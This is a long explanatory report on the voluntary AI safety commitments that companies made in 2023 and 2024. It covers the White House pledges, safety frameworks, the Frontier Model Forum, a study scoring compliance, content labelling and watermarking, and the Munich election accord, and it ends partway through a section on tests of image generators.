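# The AI safety commitments companies made in 2023 and 2024, and what they changed

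## What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024, and how to tell whether a promise mattered

Between July 2023 and September 2024, the leading AI developers made about a dozen public promises about how they would build and release their systems. They promised to test models before release, protect them from theft, label synthetic images and keep their tools from producing sexual images of children. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised computing power for safety research, and a few companies said they would halt work on a model if they could not make it safe enough. The promises were voluntary and carried no legal penalties of their own. The companies answered mainly to public opinion and to the governments that had asked for the promises.

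A few technical terms recur in the texts. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Its model weights are the learned numbers that make it up, so anyone who copies them has the model. Red-teaming means attacking or probing a model to find harmful abilities or failures. A safety framework is a company's published policy for measuring and managing severe risks from its models, whatever the company calls it.

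Ethical AI development covers bias, privacy, deception and abuse as well as severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the companies made promises about all of these. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) listed the signatories' pledges to research discrimination and privacy and to carry out security testing, and presented the labelling of AI content as a defence against fraud. Ten months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described image-based sexual abuse as one of the fastest-growing harmful uses of AI and called on technology companies to curb it.

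### Why the promises came when they did

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and rival companies rushed to launch similar products, according to *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (Reuters, March 2023). Disputes over copyright and deepfakes followed. Prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, warned that AI might threaten human existence. By the summer of 2023, regulators everywhere were under pressure to act, according to *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (MIT Technology Review, 2024).

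In May 2023, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI and had long let technology companies regulate themselves. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, but the rules were up to three years from taking effect, according to Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct as calls grow* (2023). Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wanted a voluntary transatlantic code to fill the gap. At the end of May, she expected a draft within weeks and thought industry could commit to a final version "very, very soon", as Reuters reported in *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023).

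The White House reasoned in much the same way. That May, President Biden and Vice-President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July the administration announced its first commitments, from seven companies. The Associated Press, in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), described them as an immediate step before a longer push for legislation in Congress, and noted that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House called the commitments a bridge to government action.

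This timing makes it harder to judge what the promises did. A company that expects a law may start to behave as the law will require, with or without a pledge. It may also sign a pledge hoping for a milder law. Some experts and smaller competitors told the Associated Press they feared regulation would favour the rich companies already in front. James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said many technology companies had a history of breaking voluntary pledges.

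### Two statements that bound nobody

People often group the commitments with two public statements that preceded them. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the first, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. The signatories did not ask anyone to withdraw an existing product or to stop AI research in general.

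Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, signed the letter (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign open letter*, 2023). It eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did not sign (PetaPixel, *Elon Musk and Tech Experts Call for a Pause on 'Dangerous' AI Experiments*, 2023). An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety, but did not agree to a pause.

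The letter contained no definition of "more powerful" and no method of verification. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run. It also argued that a joint promise might work where individual restraint would not, because the laboratories might welcome a pause but feel competitive pressure to keep going, which a public commitment from all of them would relieve. Much of the case for voluntary commitments rests on this argument, which depends on each company believing that the others will keep their word. The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that nobody could realistically carry out a moratorium without government enforcement.

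Other critics disputed the letter's priorities. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it fed exaggerated claims about AI and drew attention from harms already under way. Bender's examples included the concentration of power and damage to the information ecosystem. The institute answered that it took discrimination and misinformation seriously too.

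The statement of 30 May 2023 was far shorter. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, asked people to agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed this time, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The organisers wrote in a preamble that they wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

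Altman had not signed a letter that OpenAI could have complied with only by not training a successor to its best model. The sentence he did sign required no tests, spending or delay. It is evidence of what the executives were willing to say about the danger, but it is not a promise that anyone can hold a company to.

### The commitments, July 2023 to September 2024

A commitment differs from such a statement because the company says what it will do itself. Companies made some commitments to governments, including at the White House and at the international AI summits in Bletchley Park and Seoul. They wrote others alone, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which are safety frameworks that each company remained free to amend. The election accord and the child-safety principles of 2024 don't fit neatly into either category because groups of companies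 adopted them jointly, in the case of the child-safety principles through Thorn, a child-protection charity.

| Date | Commitment | Signatories | Subject | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI's computing-power pledge | OpenAI | A fifth of the computing power it had then secured, for research on controlling highly capable AI | Four years |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments, first round | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Testing, security and public trust | None |
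| 12 September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | The same | None |
| 19 September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards, or a halt, at set levels of capability | Depends on capability |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park testing plan | Governments and developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Government testing of frontier models | None |
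| 18 December 2023 | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Risk levels that bar release or further development | Depends on risk level |
| 16 February 2024 | Munich election accord | 20 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Deceptive AI content in elections | The 2024 elections |
| 23 April 2024 | Thorn child-safety principles | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None |
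| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Publishing safety frameworks with risk thresholds | The Paris summit, February 2025 |
| 26 July 2024 | White House commitments, third round | Apple | As in 2023 | None |
| 29 August 2024 | Agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, OpenAI | Government access to models for testing | None |
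| 12 September 2024 | White House image-abuse commitments | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft, OpenAI | Sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults | None |

Canada and the G7 group of large industrial democracies also issued voluntary codes in 2023, though companies did not sign the G7's text the way they signed the White House's.

Only three of the twelve entries set a deadline that an outsider could check. OpenAI appears in nine entries and Anthropic in eight, often with overlapping promises on the same subject, which makes it hard to trace an action to a particular pledge. For example, when Anthropic let the British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) test its Claude 3.5 model before release, it was acting in line with both its White House commitment and the Bletchley plan.

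### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023, five days after the first White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), lists four aims: to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to their safety. The founders defined frontier models narrowly, as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

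When the Forum began, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, wrote that it might also be the first true AI lobby. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the companies' progress for MIT Technology Review, doubted that working with a non-profit the companies fund was in the spirit of their pledge to share safety information. He also saw a use for it, since competitors would not normally share such information with one another.

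The Frontier Model Forum's members did not sign an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities until March 2025, twenty months after its founding, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The White House signatories had promised to establish or join a forum for this purpose. The Forum was founded five days after that promise, so the timing doesn't show whether the founders created it to meet the promise or accepted the promise because they already planned a forum.

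The Forum's members do score higher than the other White House signatories on public evidence of keeping their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The six Forum members averaged 74.4% and the other ten 40.7%. Membership may not have caused the gap. The Forum admits companies that build frontier models and already show some commitment to safety, and several of the White House promises fit such companies better than they fit firms that mostly build on other companies' models.

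### Compliance and additionality

Compliance means that a company did what it committed to do. Additionality means that the commitment led it to do something it would not have done otherwise. A company that already pays outside specialists to red-team every model before release can sign a promise to red-team its models and comply fully without changing anything. If a company with no testing at all signs the same promise and then tests only half its models, it has broken the promise, but it is doing more testing because it signed.

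Five questions bring out both things in each case.

1. What did the company promise? Some wording is too loose to break. The White House signatories committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and Wang and colleagues found it very hard to say what would count as enough.

2. By when? The White House commitments took effect at once and were to last until regulation covered the same ground, so a signatory could always describe its work as in progress.

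3. Who could check? The candidates are a government body with access to the model, outside researchers working from published documents, or the company alone. The White House set up no way to monitor its commitments. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

4. Did the company do it? Silence is weak evidence of failure, especially on security, where a company has good reason to keep details to itself. A zero from Wang and colleagues means that they found no adequate public proof; the company may still have done the work.

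5. Would the company have done it anyway? Its conduct before it signed is one guide, and the conduct of similar companies that never signed is another. Cost matters too. All 16 signatories publish what their models can do, which is also how they sell them, so that record reveals little about the pledge. A delayed release or an expensive safeguard that competitors went without would count for much more.

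The last question is the hardest for outsiders to answer. A year after the first White House commitments, Bommasani could not tell whether the companies would have taken the same measures without them. He and his co-authors later proposed that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they had done about each part and whether the commitment had changed their plans. The White House had not asked for such a report in 2023.

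## The eight commitments to the White House

Seven companies made these commitments on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups them under safety, security and trust. The companies that joined later accepted essentially the same list.

### What the signatories promised

1. Red-teaming. Companies would test major new models before the public got them, with their own staff and with independent experts. The tests would give "significant attention" to help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to cyberattacks, to what a model can do when connected to tools or physical systems, to its ability to copy itself, and to societal risks such as discrimination.

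2. Information sharing. Companies would set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. They would work towards exchanging information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

3. Security of model weights. Companies would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, store them securely, limit access to staff whose jobs require it and run a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company remained free to publish its weights if it chose to.

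4. Outside reporting. Companies would offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who find weaknesses in their AI systems and report them responsibly, or would add those systems to an existing bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws.

5. Labelling. Companies would develop watermarks or provenance data for AI-generated sound and images, along with a tool for checking whether a particular item came from their own system.

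6. Public reports. For each significant new model, companies would publish its capabilities, its limitations, its suitable and unsuitable uses, the safety evaluations they had run, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests.

7. Research on societal risks. Companies would give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy. They also committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children.

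8. Society's greatest challenges. Companies would support the use of frontier AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, help students and workers to train, and help citizens to understand the technology.

The wording of the commitments varies in strength. Companies "will" treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, but they only "work toward" sharing information. They may leave dangerous capabilities out of a public report if disclosure would be irresponsible. The labelling promise applies to systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark, and companies have no deadline for developing one.

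The red-teaming clause is among the most detailed, yet a company could comply with it and still release a model that did badly in testing. The preamble refers to a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but none of the eight commitments sets a rule for when to withhold a model. Companies first tied test results to release decisions in their own safety frameworks, starting with Anthropic's in September 2023.

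### Who signed, and for which models

In September 2023, according to the White House, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients convened industry leaders to announce that eight more companies had joined the first seven. Apple signed in July 2024.

The 16 signatories do different work. OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, while Palantir mostly sells software that runs on other developers' models. A promise to guard model weights means little to a company that hardly develops models. Wang and colleagues were sceptical of giving every signatory the same list, and recommended writing commitments for a particular company or role in the chain from model developer to finished product.

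The scope clause further limited the commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed the models that made up this frontier, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. The signatories therefore did not promise red-teaming, bounties, watermarks or reports for any generative model that the public could already use. CNAS (2023), a national security think tank in Washington, pointed out this limit three days after the announcement.

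The clause affects five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, security for model weights, reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties, labelling of AI-generated content, and public reports on models. The other three do not depend on a particular model.

The White House text also leaves the meaning of "current" unclear. If it means July 2023, the promises cover every later model more powerful than GPT-4. If the frontier moves as the industry advances, they cover only models more powerful than all existing ones, and a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to test anything.

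In September 2023 the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This suited new signatories such as Cohere and IBM better, because each would sooner or later improve on its own best model, even if it never built the most powerful one in the world. The new wording still left out products already on sale and new models that were cheaper or more specialised than the company's best but no more powerful.

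### Reporting on the promises

The White House set no deadline, appointed no monitor and asked for no progress report. The public reports promised in the sixth commitment cover individual models, so they do not have to mention the other commitments.

Eight signatories published some account of their progress anyway: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Wang and colleagues did not accept all of their claims. Meta, for example, counted its public material about its models as information sharing, but the commitment concerns exchanges with other companies and governments. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme without saying whether it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's web page, which lists each commitment beside the action the company has taken.

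Biden's executive order on AI was revoked after the change of administration, but Wang and colleagues found that nobody had undone the commitments his administration had obtained from companies.

### Turning the text into 480 scores

The White House had not defined what would count as keeping each promise, so Wang and colleagues had to decide this before they could measure compliance. They took 30 indicators word for word from the text of the commitments, two to seven for each, and rated 16 companies on every indicator, producing 480 scores.

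The researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies up to 31 December 2024, and used an automated search to find more. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so a company could raise its score by publishing more about work it was already doing.

Two members of the team independently scored every indicator and gave a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, because the final scores are split almost evenly between yes and no. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

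OpenAI, for example, scored two out of three, or 66.7%, for the security of its model weights. The three indicators were secure storage and handling of the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access limited to the staff who need it. General cloud security did not count, because the company had to describe protections for the weights in particular. OpenAI earned one point for describing secure research environments that protect its weights, and another for describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. The researchers found no public evidence of a programme to detect insider threats.

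Only Anthropic published evidence that earned the insider-threat point. OpenAI may well have an undisclosed insider-threat programme. For each of the three indicators, at least one company had disclosed adequate information, so Wang and colleagues thought the others could say more without helping a thief.

### The results

The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting documents.

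| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every listed risk |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two showed that they shared non-public information with government |
| Weight security | 3 | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |
| Outside reporting | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
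| Labelling | 4 | 92% | Half the companies passed automatically |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five published adequate safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

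The published versions of the study differ on two of these averages. Wang and colleagues' abstract gives the overall mean as 52% on the conference proceedings page but 54% in the conference paper. The results in both the conference paper and the full version give 53.3%. The individual scores in the table total 256 out of 480 points, which confirms that 53.3% is the figure to use.

The study's abstract gives the average score for weight security as 17%, while its results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers gave all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. The companies received 11 of 48 points (22.9%) with Palantir's three and 8 of 48 (17%) without them. The study's text also lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, although the table gives it 100%. The 22.9% figure matches the table,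 but 17% is closer to the average for the companies with weights to protect, since the 15 other signatories received 8 of 45 points, or about 18%.

The low score for outside reporting is perhaps the most surprising. A bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company has little reason to keep one secret, and the lack of any public document is fairly good evidence that the company has no such programme. Wang and colleagues connected the result with earlier research showing that unclear company policies discourage independent researchers, who may fear legal action if they probe a system.

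Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, so the average score was 12.5%. Both earned it through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They signed these in August 2024, more than a year after promising to work towards sharing information with governments. The other signatories dealt with officials in many ways, including government contracts and testimony to Congress, but the researchers gave the point only for a lasting arrangement to share information that was not already public.

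### Where the scores mislead

The 92% for labelling is a poor measure of how well companies label their output, because eight of the 16 make no models that produce images or sound and received all four points automatically. The other eight averaged about 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Apple scored zero because it had announced plans to label images but had not shown that it was doing so. A company could also earn these points by announcing a watermark, regardless of what happened to the mark once an image circulated.

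In all, the researchers awarded 36 points for promises that did not apply to the company, including three to Palantir for weight security and one to Amazon, whose Nova models produce no sound. Excluding those points lowers the overall result to about 50%.

It also widens the gap between the Frontier Model Forum's members and the other companies from 34 percentage points to 40. The members earned 74% of the points available to them, and the other companies earned 34%.

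Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Each member received two points solely because it belonged to the Forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. These two indicators account for about five of the 34 percentage points between the groups in the original scores. The Forum's members signed their agreement to exchange such information only after the scoring period had ended, though they may have passed warnings to one another before then.

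The first seven companies to sign also scored higher, averaging 69.0% compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The later group still had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. This pattern largely overlaps with the one for Forum membership, because the first seven were the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, much like the weaker companies in the second round.

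The red-teaming scores depended heavily on how companies described their work. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones, but earned nothing because it had not explained which risks the internal tests covered or how it had organised the external ones. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the external red-teaming point by taking part in the same public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Taking part in that event probably does not demonstrate a more serious testing programme than running 21 separate exercises.

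The zero for public understanding also reflects a strict reading. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. The researchers gave no point for it because its stated purpose was to improve understanding of what AI can do, while the commitment also mentions AI's nature, limitations and impact. Another scorer could reasonably have given both companies the point.

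### Bias, privacy and the protection of children

The clauses on bias, privacy and children cover much of what people usually mean by ethical AI, and they were the hardest to score. A researcher can check a promise to publish test results by looking for the results, but a promise "generally" to advance privacy includes nothing so specific to check. It could mean collecting less personal data, publishing research, giving users more control or hiring more privacy staff, and a company can do any of these while making privacy worse elsewhere in its business.

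Wang and colleagues dealt with this by giving credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Ten companies earned the privacy point. Apple earned it for research and for Private Cloud Compute, a system for processing AI requests privately. Meta published a guide to privacy in generative AI and expanded its privacy teams, while Palantir had a privacy engineering team and a series of articles about its approach. Anthropic scored zero because the researchers found nothing relevant. These scores cannot show whether Meta protects personal information better than Anthropic does.

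The child-protection score has the same weakness. Eleven companies earned the point, several for working with Thorn. Meta earned it for partnerships with Thorn and with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that receives reports of child abuse material. The researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they awarded the point anyway because their rule was to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Protecting children could also mean stopping a model from generating abuse images or supervising how young children use a chatbot, and the commitment does not distinguish between these aims.

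The indicators cover bias least well. The seventh commitment's title includes research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but none of its four indicators measures such research. The researchers took the indicators from a later sentence, which mentions trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. They also did not count fairness as AI safety, so Adobe received no credit under this commitment for its fairness research.

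The sixth commitment was a better test because it requires companies to discuss a model's effects on fairness and bias in their public reports. Seven of the 16 companies earned that point, but the researchers did not apply the standard evenly. OpenAI earned it for assessing weapons risks and effects on different industries and occupations in the system card for its o1 model. Meta reported tests for weapons, cyberattacks and child safety, but lost the point because its model card did not cover fairness and bias.

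Wang and colleagues questioned whether commitments this general mean anything. A company could almost always find some activity that fits a promise to advance privacy or protect children, so the companies risked very little by making it.

### What the companies said a year later

In July 2024, before the study appeared, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done to meet the commitments. Six replied, and Inflection declined to comment. Inflection's founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had by then moved to Microsoft. The magazine asked outside experts to review the answers.

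The magazine rated progress on testing as "good". All six companies said that internal and external testers had probed their models. Anthropic had let METR, a research non-profit, examine whether Claude 3.5 could act autonomously, and Google had tested its Gemini model on elections, societal risks and national security. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, still wanted independent researchers to have broader access to the companies' models. The magazine said information sharing needed more work. The companies listed many consortia and research partnerships, but it was unclear how much real change these would bring.

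Amazon and Microsoft were among the companies that told the magazine they used external testers. When Wang and colleagues scored the companies five months later, they found no public evidence of this for Amazon. Microsoft had written about building up its capacity for external red-teaming, but had not made clear whether outsiders had tested its models. Both companies may have told the magazine the truth, but they had published too little for outsiders to confirm it.

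Bommasani, who later co-wrote the study, wanted companies to show the results of their work as well as describe it. Meta, Amazon and Anthropic had all mentioned their work with Thorn, for example, but he wanted them to explain how it reduced the risks to children. The magazine's survey and the later scores both record what companies did, but neither measures whether it worked.

A more critical account of the first year, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, described adherence as patchy, drawing on the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. President Biden had called the commitments "real" and "concrete". A White House spokesperson, Robyn Patterson, told MIT Technology Review that the administration was grateful for the progress and that the president still wanted Congress to pass a law.

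### Whether the commitments changed anything

Bommasani's own study could not settle his doubt about whether the commitments had changed anything, because he, Wang and their colleagues scored the companies only once, at the end of 2024. They had no comparable scores from before July 2023 to show whether the companies had improved. They also had no scores for similar companies that never signed, such as the French developer Mistral, so it is harder to separate the effect of the commitments from that of commercial pressure or expected laws.

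Some of the accepted evidence also describes work that began before the companies signed. The automated search went back to the start of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, and some sources are older still. Meta earned two points under the eighth commitment with documents from 2022, one about a climate research partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and the other about a free course in deep learning. Salesforce earned its child protection point through a technology task force that Thorn had described in 2019, four years before Salesforce signed.

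## Labelling AI-generated content and protecting the 2024 elections

The White House signatories scored highest on labelling, but Wang and colleagues based those scores on company documents. A label helps only if it is still there when someone sees the image. Outsiders can test this without a company's cooperation by generating an image, uploading it to a social platform and checking whether the label is still there.

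### How signed metadata and watermarks work

Companies mark AI-generated content mainly by attaching a signed record to the file or by hiding a pattern in the image, sound or video itself.

The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials. Six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, teamed up in 2021 to develop it, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), oversees it. Marking and checking an image takes four steps.

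1. The generator makes the image and writes a short record naming the tool and stating that AI produced the image.
2. Software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image's content, and adds it to the record.
3. The company signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.
4. Anyone with a checking tool can compare the signature with a list of trusted signers and recalculate the hash. If somebody has altered the image or the record, the check fails.

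The signature can expose a forged record but not the removal of one. The record is stored in the file alongside the pixels, so copying only the pixels leaves it behind. Social platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025). Users can also lose it by accident. *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, an article in The Decoder, reports that saving a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, with the download button preserved the credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them. Most cameras never write such a record, as the digital-rights group EFF points out, so its absence does not indicate whether a photograph is real.

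An invisible watermark avoids this problem because it is part of the picture. Google's version is called SynthID. A watermarking system typically uses a secret key to choose a pattern of pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Some systems add the pattern to a finished image, while others add it to the random noise from which a diffusion model builds the image. A detector with the right key then runs a statistical test for the pattern. A good watermark should survive ordinary handling of the image, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated images have a problem of credibility, not creativity*.

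A watermark is useless without the right detector, though. In October 2025 OpenAI kept its detector for Sora videos for internal use, and the Washington Post reported that the public could not use Google's either. Rijsbosch and colleagues had run a Google detection tool earlier that year, so access may have differed between products. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested Google's Gemini chatbot on images that Gemini had made. The chatbot identified them in all five tests, even with the visible watermark removed, but it cannot detect other companies' watermarks.

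Companies have some reason to restrict access to their detectors. Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough* describes how an attacker with unlimited access to a detector can use it to work out how the watermark operates. If the companies shared a single watermarking system, people would need only one detector, but rivals would have to agree on the system and keep it secure.

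The two methods work better together. A company can store a fingerprint of each image in a database, or hide a watermark in the image that points to the signed record. Either can recover the record after a platform has stripped it, but the platform still has to check the image for a watermark or a matching fingerprint.

### The Munich accord

Twenty companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. They promised "reasonable precautions", according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The list later grew to 27 and includes both kinds of company that labelling needs: makers of generators, such as OpenAI, Stability AI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and operators of platforms, such as Meta, TikTok, Snap and X. Midjourney, which makes a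 popular image generator, is not on the list.

The accord covers AI-generated audio, video and images that falsely show what candidates, election officials and other important figures in an election said or did, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. AI-written text falls outside it. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists eight commitments, which amount to the following:

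1. Develop and use technology that reduces the risks from deceptive election content.
2. Assess the models within the accord's scope for those risks.
3. Try to detect such content on the company's platforms.
4. Try to respond appropriately to what the company detects.
5. Help the whole industry to withstand deceptive content.
6. Tell the public how the company is dealing with it.
7. Keep working with civil society groups and academics.
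8. Support public awareness and media literacy.

The third and fourth commitments require a company only to try, and the company decides what response is appropriate. Some of the others include examples that a signatory "might" follow. The accord's title limits it to the 2024 elections, so it had an end date, unlike the White House commitments.

The accord did not mention open-source generators that lack safeguards, a gap that Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, pointed out in Governing's *Big Tech's New Rules of the Road for AI and Elections*. Anyone can download such a model and run it without its developer knowing. Norden expected that even if every signatory kept its word, the accord would slow the deceptive use of AI but not protect the election from it. He also asked whether the companies would report their progress at least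 every quarter.

### What the signatories reported

The signatories did not report that often. Three months after the accord was signed in Munich, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers were complaining that they had seen too little concrete action. That May, Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories asking what they had done. Progress updates appeared on the accord's website in September, and in December the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 companies asking for more information.

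The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compares the answers from all three rounds. Warner heard from 85% of the companies, but fewer than half supplied an update for the website, and only 12 replied to the Brennan Center. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok took part every time. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments across the three rounds, and 75% in their letters to Warner.

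The Brennan Center used each company's account to rate every commitment as met, partly met, or in a third category that combined "not met" and "no information". For each commitment, it kept the company's best rating from the three rounds. It excused companies from commitments that did not fit their business, so Arm, which designs processors, did not need a policy on deceptive posts.

The method was also generous because the reviewers accepted the companies' claims as true without checking them against outside evidence (Brennan Center, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025). Google earned full marks on public education by describing election information panels, support for fact-checkers and €25 million for media literacy. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without naming a specific measure.

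A low rating therefore mostly reflected a lack of reporting. Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5% came from reports that companies never submitted and 34.5% from commitments that they left out of the reports they did submit. Anthropic's reply to Warner, for example, covered seven commitments, but the company got no credit for the eighth because the reply did not mention educating the public. A lack of reporting is stronger evidence of failure on the sixth commitment, since a signatory that answered nobody had at best a weak claim to be keeping the public informed.

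The review does not establish how much of the reported work the accord caused. The Munich Security Conference describes the accord as building on work the companies were already doing.

### Tests of image generators

In *Missing the Mark* (2026), published in *Policy & Internet*, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators without relying on the companies' reports alone. They made at least two images with each system, one from the harmless prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the image files for metadata, Content Credentials and known watermarks, and read each system's documentation and any available code.

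The study found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%). Twelve systems used metadata, five of them Content Credentials, and eight used an invisible watermark. Gemini used both methods. In five of the 19 systems, only some images carried a mark. Nine systems (18%) could put a visible label on the image, but in five of those the user could remove or avoid it, for instance by paying. The remaining four systems match the 8% given in the study's abstract.

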